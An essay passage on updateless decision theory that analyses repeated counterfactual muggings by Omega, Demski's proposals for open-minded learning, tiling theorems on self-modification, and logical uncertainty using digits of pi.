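An agent that wants the same answer whether it bargains before or after learning an outcome therefore has to fix its weights in advance. With fixed weights and linear utility, the number of requests doesn't affect the answer. If the agent wants the size of the trade to matter, it has to settle when the parties bargain and which offers the bargain covers. Geometric UDT compares whole policies, so it puts every offer in the prior into one bargain. An agent whose prior doesn't include Omega's offers, and which learns of them only as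 they arrive, would have to decide at each visit whether to reopen the bargain and which disagreement point to use.

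## What does repetition reveal about how a decision procedure learns?

The calculations so far have assumed a prior that describes the problem correctly, with an honest Omega and a fair coin. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asks how an agent could have acquired such a prior. Someone might have built the agent with that prior and put it straight into the problem, but this isn't very realistic. A more realistic agent has existed for a while, learned a fair amount about the world, and gathered enough evidence to be confident that it is dealing with Omega.

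Demski adds that this isn't enough for an updateless agent, because its prior must also contain nothing else that sways its decision, not even possibilities that its evidence has since ruled out.

### Lizards in a broad prior

An agent can learn which problem it faces only if its prior is broad, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Demski's example of a broad prior is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to worlds with shorter programs. Such a prior includes many strange worlds, including ones like Lizard World, where lizards reward updateful behaviour.

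Lizard World can change the agent's choice even if its prior probability is far below the 50% that Demski gives it. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World 1% and Earth 99%, and the lizards pay a fixed reward for each request the agent would refuse on Earth. Paying Omega is then worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, so the agent refuses if the lizards offer more than $490,050 per refusal. This threshold stays the same even if the agent lives on Earth for a thousand weeks without seeing a lizard, because UDT keeps using the 1% prior instead of the agent's current belief.

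Wei Dai objected in the comments that ordinary Bayesian agents, which do update on evidence, can have the same problem. Such an agent might start out believing that a god who otherwise never intervenes will probably reward it after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Dai asked how this differs in principle from refusing Omega for the sake of a reward in another branch, and why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve the problem by making such gods improbable.

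Demski agreed that the god is a problem but thought the lizards were harder to deal with. An updateful agent has three defences against strange gods. Evidence can make these gods less probable, a prior that favours simple hypotheses can penalise them from the start, and people can correct the agent's estimates of how good each option is. Evidence and feedback don't help UDT with the lizards because they don't change a prior probability, and Demski doubted that a preference for simplicity would rule the lizards out.

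Evidence doesn't help with Dai's god either, since an agent would observe the same things before death whether or not a god who never intervenes before then exists. Here an updateful agent also needs a sensible prior, as Dai suggested. But the lizards are still a separate problem, because the agent can see that it isn't in Lizard World but UDT gives it no way to use that fact.

Demski was less sure about simplicity. Lizards that care about Earth in particular need a longer description than lizards that reward behaviour in many worlds. If utility has an upper limit, lizards that spread their rewards over many worlds can offer less for decisions on Earth. But they could reward only agents that refuse every mugging in every other world, so a single payment on Earth would forfeit the whole reward.

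Another commenter doubted that strange worlds would push an agent in any particular direction, since for every world that rewards refusal there might be one that punishes it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but thought it unlikely that all these incentives would cancel out. In the example above, adding a world with a probability of 0.9% where lizards reward payment just as generously would leave the original lizards ahead by only 0.1 percentage points, but they could still get the agent to refuse by offering about ten times as much. Demski's revised claim is that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably face many situations where possibilities it knows to be false influence it more than what it knows about its own branch.

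### Two ways to require learning

Demski proposes two conditions that would make an agent learn. Let *P*₀ be the agent's prior, and let *Pₙ* be the probabilities it would hold if it updated *P*₀ on everything it had observed by time *n*.

- Learning-UDT: for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to *Pₙ*.
- Eventual Learning: at each time *t*, the agent obeys UDT with *Pₙ* as its prior, where *n* = *f*(*t*) and the function *f* never decreases and grows without bound.

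An agent that follows Eventual Learning abandons its older probabilities. Learning-UDT is more demanding, because the agent's later decisions must suit both its old and new probabilities. When a reader asked why an agent that acts on *P*₀ at some point should keep doing so, Demski clarified that the condition covers every decision after a certain time.

For Omega's weekly visits about a single coin, no agent can satisfy Learning-UDT. According to *P*₀, it should pay every week. According to *P*₁, which includes the news that the coin landed tails, it should refuse every week. With fresh coins the condition is easy to meet, because every *Pₙ* from before the latest flip recommends paying. (A footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* claims that a completely updateful agent would satisfy Learning-UDT. With the clarified definition, that seems to be true only of Eventual Learning, since on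 a single coin such an agent refuses forever, contrary to *P*₀.)

Eventual Learning doesn't specify how quickly *f* grows, but the speed matters. Demski wants slow learning, so that an agent facing muggings on independent coins eventually learns to pay. The next table compares four illustrative schedules of my own for an agent that values every dollar equally and already expects Omega's offers.

| Probabilities the agent uses in week *t* | One coin, revealed in week 1 | A fresh coin each week |
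|---|---|---|
| *Pₜ*, everything it knows | never pays | never pays |
| *Pₜ₋₁*, everything except this week's news | pays once | always pays |
| What it knew in week *t*/10, rounded down | pays nine times | always pays |
| *P*₀, its original prior | always pays | always pays |

An agent that always uses *P*₀ is an ordinary updateless agent and violates Eventual Learning. The other three agents satisfy it. A one-week delay is enough to make an agent treat the two kinds of repetition differently, even without risk aversion or bargaining.

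### The age of the news

One agent decides in week *t* using what it knew in week *t*/10, rounded down. In weeks 1 to 9 that is week 0, so it uses its original prior and pays Omega $100 each week, for a total of $900. In week 10 it uses what it knew in week 1, when Omega announced that the coin had landed tails, so it refuses to pay then and in every later week.

If Omega flips a new coin every week, the latest result is always too recent for the agent to use. In week 50, for example, the agent uses what it knew in week 5, so it gives the week 50 coin an even chance and pays if that coin landed tails.

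Now suppose Omega makes a single demand for $100,000 in week 1, against a reward of $10 million on heads. The agent pays in full. But if Omega collects $100 weekly, the agent pays only nine times, which is worth about $896 at the same discount factor of 0.999. For an agent with a fixed prior, the single payment was equivalent to paying $100 every week forever.

The agent can refuse after a delay even without repetition. If Omega announces in week 1 that the coin landed tails and makes its only request, for $100, in week 10, the agent refuses even though it has never paid Omega anything.

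| What Omega does with one coin that lands tails | What the agent pays |
|---|---|
| Announces the result in week 1 and asks for $100 every week | $900 |
| Announces the result in week 1 and asks for $100,000 that week | $100,000 |
| Announces the result in week 1 and makes a thousand $100 requests that week | $100,000 |
| Announces the result in week 1 and asks for $100 once, in week 10 | nothing |
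| Flips in week 1 but announces the result in week 10, and asks for $100 then | $100 |

The agent refuses once enough time has passed since it learned the result. The number of requests has no effect of its own, and neither does how long ago the coin was flipped. The agent eventually refuses weekly requests because time passes between them, but it would also refuse a single request that came late enough.

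How much time is enough depends on the schedule. Under this schedule, the agent starts to use news from week *s* in week 10*s*. If it first hears from Omega in week 100, it pays through week 999, which makes 900 payments, or $90,000. Eventual Learning requires only that the payments on one coin stop at some point, so it doesn't determine whether an agent should pay 9 times or 900 times.

Under the same schedule, an agent can also learn to ignore Lizard World. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a 50% probability and the lizards pay $5,000 for each request the agent would refuse on Earth. Under the prior, refusing has an expected value of $2,500 and paying has an expected value of $2,475, so the agent refuses. It sees in week 1 that it is on Earth and starts to use that fact in week 10. If Omega flips a fresh coin each week, the agent refuses for nine weeks and then pays after every tails,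 which is the kind of learning Demski hopes for.

If Omega reveals a single coin in week 1, this agent never pays, at first because of the lizards and later because it has updated on the result. If Omega reveals the coin in week 20 instead, the agent already knows it is on Earth but won't use the result until week 200, so it pays 180 times. A delay therefore helps with Omega only if the agent learns about its surroundings well before it learns about the coin.

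### A reason to change itself

In week 9, the ten-week agent still gives heads a probability of one half. At those odds, paying from week 10 onwards is worth about $4.9 million, but the agent can foresee that it will refuse. It therefore has a reason to bind itself to pay, or to rewrite its own program so that it keeps using its original prior. In week 10, it would pay up to $100,000 to escape that obligation.

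A dealer could exploit this by selling the agent a binding contract for $1,000 in week 9 and a release from it for another $1,000 in week 10. An agent that foresaw the second sale would insist on a contract that nobody could cancel. It would then pay Omega forever, as an updateless agent does.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* ends with a dialogue in which an imaginary critic argues that an updating agent is dynamically inconsistent. Its later choices depart from its earlier plan, so it has an incentive to make itself updateless. The critic adds that UDT departs from the best play in a branch only when there is a good reason, and that Demski's condition requires the agent to ignore such reasons.

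Demski replies that nobody had proved UDT avoids modifying itself. Researchers call such a proof a tiling theorem because it shows that a property of an agent repeats over time, like tiles across a floor. Demski also thinks that an agent with a broad prior probably would modify itself out of ignorance, and that the critic's "good reason" is only as good as the prior behind it.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched some tiling theorems for UDT. The simplest covers UDT 1.1, a version that chooses its whole policy in one calculation. It assumes fairness, which here means that the agent expects its results to depend only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

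Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and the agent never has to trust a later decision. They also prove a theorem for UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, but under stronger assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes only one other decision, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that binds itself to pay Omega every week forever. They expect some such limit to remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe in a finite time how a change to infinitely many decisions turns out. They also admit that it is rather strong to assume the agent values its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be.

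A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that UDT would preserve itself, or "tile", because an agent's later decision may correlate with different things than its earlier one. A human programming an AI probably decides much as other humans would, while a superintelligence making the same decision a thousand years later would probably decide more as other superintelligences do. The earlier agent might not want its successor to act on correlations that the earlier agent can't use itself. Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, and that it would be in the spirit of UDT to assume the correlations are the same for both decisions. The commenter agreed that this would defeat the counterexample but thought it too big an assumption for practical purposes.

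Omega's weekly visits are fair in the required sense, since Omega cares only whether the agent pays. UDT 1.1 therefore has no reason to modify itself there, whereas the ten-week agent does. This is an advantage for UDT, but the theorem evaluates every policy using the agent's own prior, so it doesn't establish that the prior is good. An agent that refuses Omega forever because of the lizards may not want to modify itself either. Demski's guess that a broad prior would lead to self-modification might still be right, because a broad prior also includes unfair worlds that reward self-modification for its own sake.

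### Which facts should count?

A delay applies to all facts equally, but UDT can already use some evidence immediately. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some demonstration flips before the real one. The stakes are a $10 payment and a $100 prize. In their version Omega asks for money on heads, but this report switches the sides to match Nesov's version.

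Suppose that on heads Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration it actually saw. UDT 1.1 then uses those flips to estimate the coin's bias, and pays only if it estimates that the chance of tails was below 10/11. After *n* demonstration tails in a row, the chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the agent is indifferent after nine and refuses after ten.

Now suppose that Omega pays the reward with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across every demonstration it might have seen. UDT 1.1 then ignores the demonstration and always pays. It uses a piece of information exactly when Omega's prediction takes that information as given, however old the information is. By this test, an agent should never act on the single coin's result, even in the thousandth week, because when the coin lands heads Omega still predicts what the agent would have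 done on tails.

Demski's main argument for changing a prior concerns a different kind of uncertainty. In the dialogue, people know exactly what humans value and want to build an AI that follows UDT, but they can't tell which of two candidates for the human prior is correct. Acting on an even mixture of the two might be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. Even the critic agrees that the AI should find out which prior is correct and use it. Demski answers that people are in the same position as this AI, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

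This gives an agent a good reason to stop obeying the lizards if it comes to think that it should never have taken them seriously in its prior. It is a much weaker reason to stop paying Omega, because learning that a fair coin landed tails doesn't show that one half was the wrong prior probability. Eventual Learning doesn't distinguish between these cases. Demski uses it to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and does not endorse it as a rule that every rational agent must obey.

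The alternative is to keep UDT and assume that branches have only limited effects on one another. The critic objects that an agent with this assumption is deluding itself unless reality is limited in the same way. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality doesn't rule out Lizard World or endless muggings on one coin, but compares the assumption to the assumption that there are no traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. Theorists who want to study learning often assume this because it isn't rational to explore if any new action might be fatal.

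### Paying sometimes

Martín Soto doubted that any compromise could avoid the basic dilemma, which is that an agent that updates can be harmed by what it learns, while one that never updates stays tied to its prior. When Demski suggested accepting Omega's offer only some of the time, Soto replied that an agent facing five identical problems could update in some and stay updateless in the others. It would gain useful information from the problems where it updates and strategic consistency from the rest. But it couldn't have both in any single problem, so the dilemma would be no weaker.

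The ten-week agent illustrates Soto's point. In each of the first nine weeks, it pays $100 that it knows it will never get back. From the tenth week on, it departs from a policy that has an expected value of $4,950 under its prior.

Demski answered that the two views are compatible, since the proposal was mainly about repeated situations. The agent does gain something from the compromise over the whole series. If the coin landed tails, it never loses more than $900, or an average of $9 a week over a hundred weeks and 90 cents a week over a thousand. If the coin landed heads, it wins $90,000. But judged by the prior, at the earlier discount factor, this policy is worth less than 1% as much as always paying.

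Soto also questioned how an agent could know which updates are safe. Even if it updated only on which beliefs it endorses, someone could punish it for doing that. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen in order to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly when it does. Soto concluded that no fully general solution exists and that researchers should study the priors humans actually have and the environment they actually face. Demski still valued the general theory and argued that its main picture often still holds as researchers make the assumptions more realistic.

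### Does a single mugging make sense on its own?

In an earlier discussion, Demski had defended repetition against Chris Leong, who accepted that it makes sense to commit to paying in future muggings but asked why an agent should pay in one that had already begun. Demski thought the response to a single mugging was more or less up to the agent, because an agent that really faces only one decision hasn't had a chance to learn, so any behaviour would be reasonable. Demski was sure only that an agent shouldn't keep refusing forever. A few early refusals would look from outside like mistakes made before the agent learned better.

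Leong replied that an agent could learn about Omega by watching others or by listening to a trustworthy witness, and that how it got the information didn't matter. Leong added that if researchers needed to understand learning, they could study a few repeated problems first without turning this one into a repeated problem. Demski agreed that an agent might recognise its first mugging but expected it to respond by generalising from similar situations, which would work much like repetition.

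I think Leong is right that the agent doesn't need to face the repeated muggings itself. A long record of Omega's dealings with other people could support a single request for $100,000 just as well as a series of small requests. But the record needs to cover many different flips. According to a footnote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski counts a coin flip as fair if it fits naturally into a sequence that comes out close to half heads, with no other pattern the agent can exploit. A thousand visits about the same flip add only one flip to such a sequence. If that flip landed tails, the agent would also never see Omega pay anyone.

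Leong also thought that the usual argument for paying was circular, because paying does better on average only if the average includes heads, and whether heads should still count is what is in dispute. Demski answered that people thinking about the problem now have to allow for both outcomes, and that the purpose of decision theory is to guide later choices. That answer works for an agent that has thought about the problem beforehand, but Leong had stipulated that this agent had not. Leong also raised the stakes, asking whether you would let someone cut off your hand because doing so would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. Demski compared this to losing a hand to save someone who would have taken the same risk for you.

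Leong eventually preferred to justify updateless choice with the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where always paying leaves the agent better off whichever way the coin lands. That argument doesn't require repetition or require the agent to care about a branch that never happened. But the earlier calculations showed that it doesn't apply to Nesov's one-sided offer.

### The original open-minded proposal

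The phrase "open-minded" comes from an earlier proposal about a different kind of learning. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, July 2023) is about agents that have not thought of some relevant possibility. When a new possibility occurs to it, a closed-minded agent keeps to its plan, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, had it known of the possibility. The open-minded agent then follows the plan that looks best by that prior, among those that match what it has already done. It doesn't update on its other observations in the usual way.

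Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, each of whom can dare or swerve. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will dare no matter what it does, while a crazy one always dares. If *p* is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring has an expected utility of −10*p* for Alice. Planning to swerve whenever the predictor dares gives her −1, so she should do that if *p* is greater than 1/10.

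At first Alice plans always to dare, because she has never thought of crazy predictors. When she sees the predictor dare, it occurs to her that it might be crazy. If she decides she should have given this possibility a probability of one half, she swerves. But a normal predictor that foresees this can dare on purpose to put the idea into her head. Macé and colleagues consider a rule under which Alice changes her plan only if doing so wouldn't let others exploit her in this way. They prefer the exploitable procedure without this rule, because the rule can make her follow a plan she now thinks was wrong from the start.

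This proposal gives a different answer from Eventual Learning for Omega's weekly visits. The agent already knew that the coin might land tails, so the announcement doesn't raise a new possibility. The agent therefore keeps the prior probability of one half and pays every week. On the second visit it may realise for the first time that Omega will keep coming back, but a prior that includes this possibility still favours paying.

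Suppose instead that the agent first thinks of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, in week 5. If the agent decides it should have given No-mega a probability of 40% all along, it should stop paying, because paying is only worthwhile when that probability is below about 33%. It would refuse a single large demand for the same reason. So the original proposal doesn't distinguish between repeated muggings and one larger mugging, or between old and new information.

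Macé and colleagues ask when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded. One possible reason is that it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse. The ten-week agent has a similar reason to bind itself in week 9, when it can foresee that it will soon act on probabilities that make it refuse.

In the discussion of Demski's post, one of the three authors noted that their proposal also let a prior change through philosophy, meaning reflection on how to set priors. Such reflection could remove the lizards even if the agent had known about them from the beginning. Demski's encyclopedia entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, defines the idea more loosely, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. By that definition, both an agent that stops paying Omega in week 10 and one that pays forever can be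 open-minded.

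## Does it matter if the coin is replaced by a fact of mathematics?

Demski offers a second version of the weekly story for readers who would be willing to pay on one coin forever. In a counterlogical mugging, a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Omega still visits every week, but each request now depends on the same binary digit of pi. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asks whether the other value of the digit still feels "just as real" as the weeks go by.

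Nesov described a single mugging of this kind in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it were even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably assign a probability of one half each to odd and even. Under that prior, paying has the same expected value as it does with a coin.

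Philosophers call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty. The answer already follows from what the agent knows, but the agent hasn't worked it out. This differs from doubt about a coin in two ways. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but no consistent world has an odd digit in that place. The agent also doesn't have to rely on Omega, because with enough time it can calculate the digit itself.

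### What would the agent do if pi were different?

Omega pays the reward only when the digit is odd, so it has to predict what the agent would do in a case that is mathematically impossible. Nesov uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, to show how this prediction could go wrong. Suppose the agent's program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. Omega never asks for money when the digit is odd, so this agent never pays. But if Omega predicts the agent's choice by simply running its program, the program will find that the digit is odd and output "pay", and the agent will collect $10,000.

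Nesov closes this loophole by having Omega replace the result of the program's parity check with "even" and run the altered program. Omega sees that it refuses and withholds the reward.

A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. Omega would then have to work out what an agent would do if 0 were odd. The commenter thought this question has no objective answer, and that the result would depend on how Omega was programmed. This problem doesn't arise if Omega asks what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit was even, since Omega can run the agent's program on that message. Nesov replied that a digit of pi has little to do with most of what an agent knows, so Omega can change it without changing much else. Changing whether 1 is even would be much harder, because so much else depends on it.

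### Paying until day 1,000

The commenter who asked why anyone should study repeated muggings thought that replacing the coin with a digit of pi might give a reason. Suppose you would have learned the digit after 1,000 days. If Omega first made its offer on day 1,001, you would already know the digit and would refuse. So perhaps an agent that meets Omega earlier should pay until the day it would have learned the digit, and then stop.

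Omega has already announced the digit, so the agent's own calculation can only confirm it. The commenter saw this difficulty, which is why the suggestion depends on when the agent would have learned the digit if Omega had never appeared.

The commenter gave no amounts, but suppose Omega asks for $100 a day, the digit is even, and the agent would have finished its calculation on day 1,000.

| What Omega asks for | What the agent pays |
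|---|---|
| $100 every day from day 1 | $99,900 |
| $100 every day from day 990 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 once, on day 1 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 once, on day 1,001 | nothing |

Omega gets fewer payments the later it first appears. The delays that satisfied Eventual Learning had the opposite effect, because in that case the agent's clock started only when Omega announced the result.

A single request, however large, tests the agent at only one stage of its calculation. If the agent pays $100,000 on day 1, this shows that it will pay when it can't yet work out the digit, but not whether it will pay once it can. Daily requests test both cases. A coin doesn't allow a similar test, since no amount of thinking would have told the agent how it landed. Two requests, one before day 1,000 and one after, would work as well as a thousand, so the important difference is how long the agent has had to think.

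A reply to the commenter questioned whether day 1,000 would be a turning point. The agent will eventually discover that the digit is even in the world where it is even, and that the same digit is odd in the counterfactual world where it is odd. Finishing the calculation is then like looking at the coin a second time. It tells the agent which world it is in, which the agent already knew, so an updateless agent has no new reason to refuse. By the original prior, an agent that stops paying on day 1,000 gives up an expected $4,950 every day from then on.

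The reply assumes that the whole calculation changes along with the digit. If Omega only simulates an agent that hears the word "even", the loophole reopens on day 1,000. The agent can pay every day until then, and afterwards pay only if its own result contradicts Omega's announcement. If the digit is even, the agent stops paying. If it is odd, the simulated agent finds the contradiction and keeps paying, so the real agent keeps collecting $10,000 a day. The agent can't do this with one large request on day 1, because it has to answer before it can calculate. Repetition therefore gives the agent an option that a higher stake doesn't, but only if Omega predicts in this way.

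### Paperclips and staples

In Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), the millionth digit of pi determines which of two agents controls a universe. You care only about making paperclips. Omega has calculated the digit and found that it is odd, so it has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and has put you in control. If the digit had been even, an agent that cares only about staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. You check the digit, and Omega is right. The staples maximiser then asks you to hand over the universe, because you would both have agreed to swap before you knew the digit.

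Before you knew the digit, you would have agreed to the deal. It turned an even chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips into an even chance of 10²⁰, ten billion times as many, and the staples maximiser stood to gain just as much. But now that you know the digit, you would lose 10¹⁰ paperclips by swapping and gain none. Making the numbers larger doesn't help, for the same reason that no reward on heads could persuade the tails party when refusal was the disagreement point.

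Dai asks how far to take the staples maximiser's reasoning. Should you also honour the deal you would have made if you hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2?

One commenter's answer was to keep the universe. The commenter argued that agents that coordinate need to set aside only information they don't all share. After a coin toss, the version of you that sees heads and the version that sees tails know different things, so a policy for both can't assume either result. But the two maximisers can both calculate the same digit of pi, so they can use it in their joint decision. The digit is odd, so the staples maximiser has nothing to offer.

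The reply was that this agent would not want to stay as it is. Suppose Omega had explained the arrangement before you could calculate the digit, and had let you replace yourself with an agent that would later swap. You should have accepted, given your probabilities at the time. The first commenter changed position more than once and ended up unsure of the right decision, and the other admitted to being similarly unsure.

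*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) turns that reply into an argument about counterfactual mugging. An AI that can't yet calculate the millionth digit has to write a program that will face Omega later. The program will have as much computing power as it needs, and the AI will receive whatever it wins or loses. For the AI, making the program pay is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. So it writes a program that pays, even though the digit may be as obvious to that program as 2 + 2 = 4. If an agent should always do what it would have committed itself to doing, it must keep caring about worlds it has proved impossible. The post presents this conclusion as startling but offers no way to avoid it.

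The argument applies only to facts that the agent was once unsure about, which also answers part of Dai's question. As a commenter pointed out, nobody would have made such a commitment about a fact as simple as 1 = 1, because they would already have known the answer.

Dai also gave a more practical example: two people are building an AI together and must choose its goals. They could agree now on fixed weights for what each of them wants, or have the AI bargain on their behalf once it knows more about what it can achieve. Myerson's theorem supports fixed weights for anyone who wants the same answer before and after an uncertain event. Dai's example raises the question of whether people should want that when they are uncertain about a mathematical fact.

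### A new digit each time

In the discussion of Dai's problem, another commenter defended paying because about half of all such digits come out each way, so an agent that might meet many Omegas, each using a different digit, does better if it always pays. The commenter conceded that bringing in other Omegas was "cheating". The commenter who favoured keeping the universe replied that dividing all possible pies at once is a different problem from getting one whole pie.

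Omega can pose that other problem by using a new digit on every visit. Take the first twenty decimal places of pi and an agent that has somehow never learned them. Twelve are odd and eight are even, so an agent that always pays when asked ends up with

12 × $10,000 − 8 × $100 = $119,200

An agent that calculates each digit and refuses to pay whenever the digit is even gets nothing, because Omega foresees the refusals. Twenty requests about the 10,000th digit would cost a paying agent $2,000, and there is no consistent world in which the agent gains anything from them.

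Dai's problem changes in the same way if there are two universes, one depending on the 10,000th digit and the other on the 10,001st. Those digits are 8 and 5, so each maximiser controls one universe. If both hand over control, they get 10²⁰ paperclips and 10²⁰ staples, compared with 10¹⁰ of each if both refuse.

If each round uses a new digit, the agent can earn its reward in the actual world. The same is true of fresh coins, but a single digit gives the agent even less reason to pay than a single coin does. After a coin lands tails, the agent can at least tell itself that it is paying for something that might have happened. One reader of Demski's post would always pay on a single coin but leaned towards never paying on a digit of pi, since a different digit would be inconsistent with everything else.

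### Learning about logic but not about physics

A later commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposed a more systematic version of that division, in which an agent keeps to its prior about physics and learns about logic. Like Soto, the commenter thought that no agent can keep perfectly to its prior and also learn.

They are divided this way because the physical world may contain traps, so an agent can't safely try everything there. But it can usually run a calculation and see the answer without harm, as long as running it has no important side effects.

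The commenter connects this position with Formal Computational Realism, the newer name for a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. (Appel is the Diffractor whom Demski credits with the bargaining idea.) The framework's hypotheses describe computations and physical states together, including which computations the physical universe carries out. In a later development of the framework, an agent first experiments with computations and then produces a program to deal with the outside world. The agent's regret, roughly how far it falls short of the best policy, should shrink towards zero as its computing power grows.

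Such an agent is supposed to stop paying if Omega keeps using the same digit as the agent gets more computing time. It should keep paying if Omega uses a new digit each round, or changes the digit every so many rounds. Demski wanted this result, but nobody has yet stated exactly when it holds or what counts as a new digit. For example, if Omega alternated between "is the digit even?" and "is the digit plus one odd?", it would be asking about the same fact in different words.

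The commenter believes that the framework implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not proved it. The two can't agree completely, because an agent that keeps to its prior about physics should go on paying forever on a single coin, whereas Demski's condition would make it stop.

The boundary between logic and physics is also disputed. In another discussion, a critic of a similar proposal cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied a sharp line between what we know by reasoning and what we know by observation, though the critic was unsure whether this causes trouble in practice. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* described a safe that contains an ordinary fact about the world and opens only for someone who can solve a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the solution.

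In Nesov's version, the boundary could affect how long an agent keeps paying in a repeated mugging. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* notes that if Omega picks at random which digit to ask about, its choice acts like a coin toss. The alternative to an even digit is then a possible world where Omega picked a different place in pi. An agent that keeps to its prior about physics should therefore pay every week on that digit, forever. If Omega was always going to use the 10,000th digit, the same agent should eventually stop. Omega's weekly requests would look the same either way, so the agent would have to know how Omega chose the digit, as it did when Omega used a power of two.
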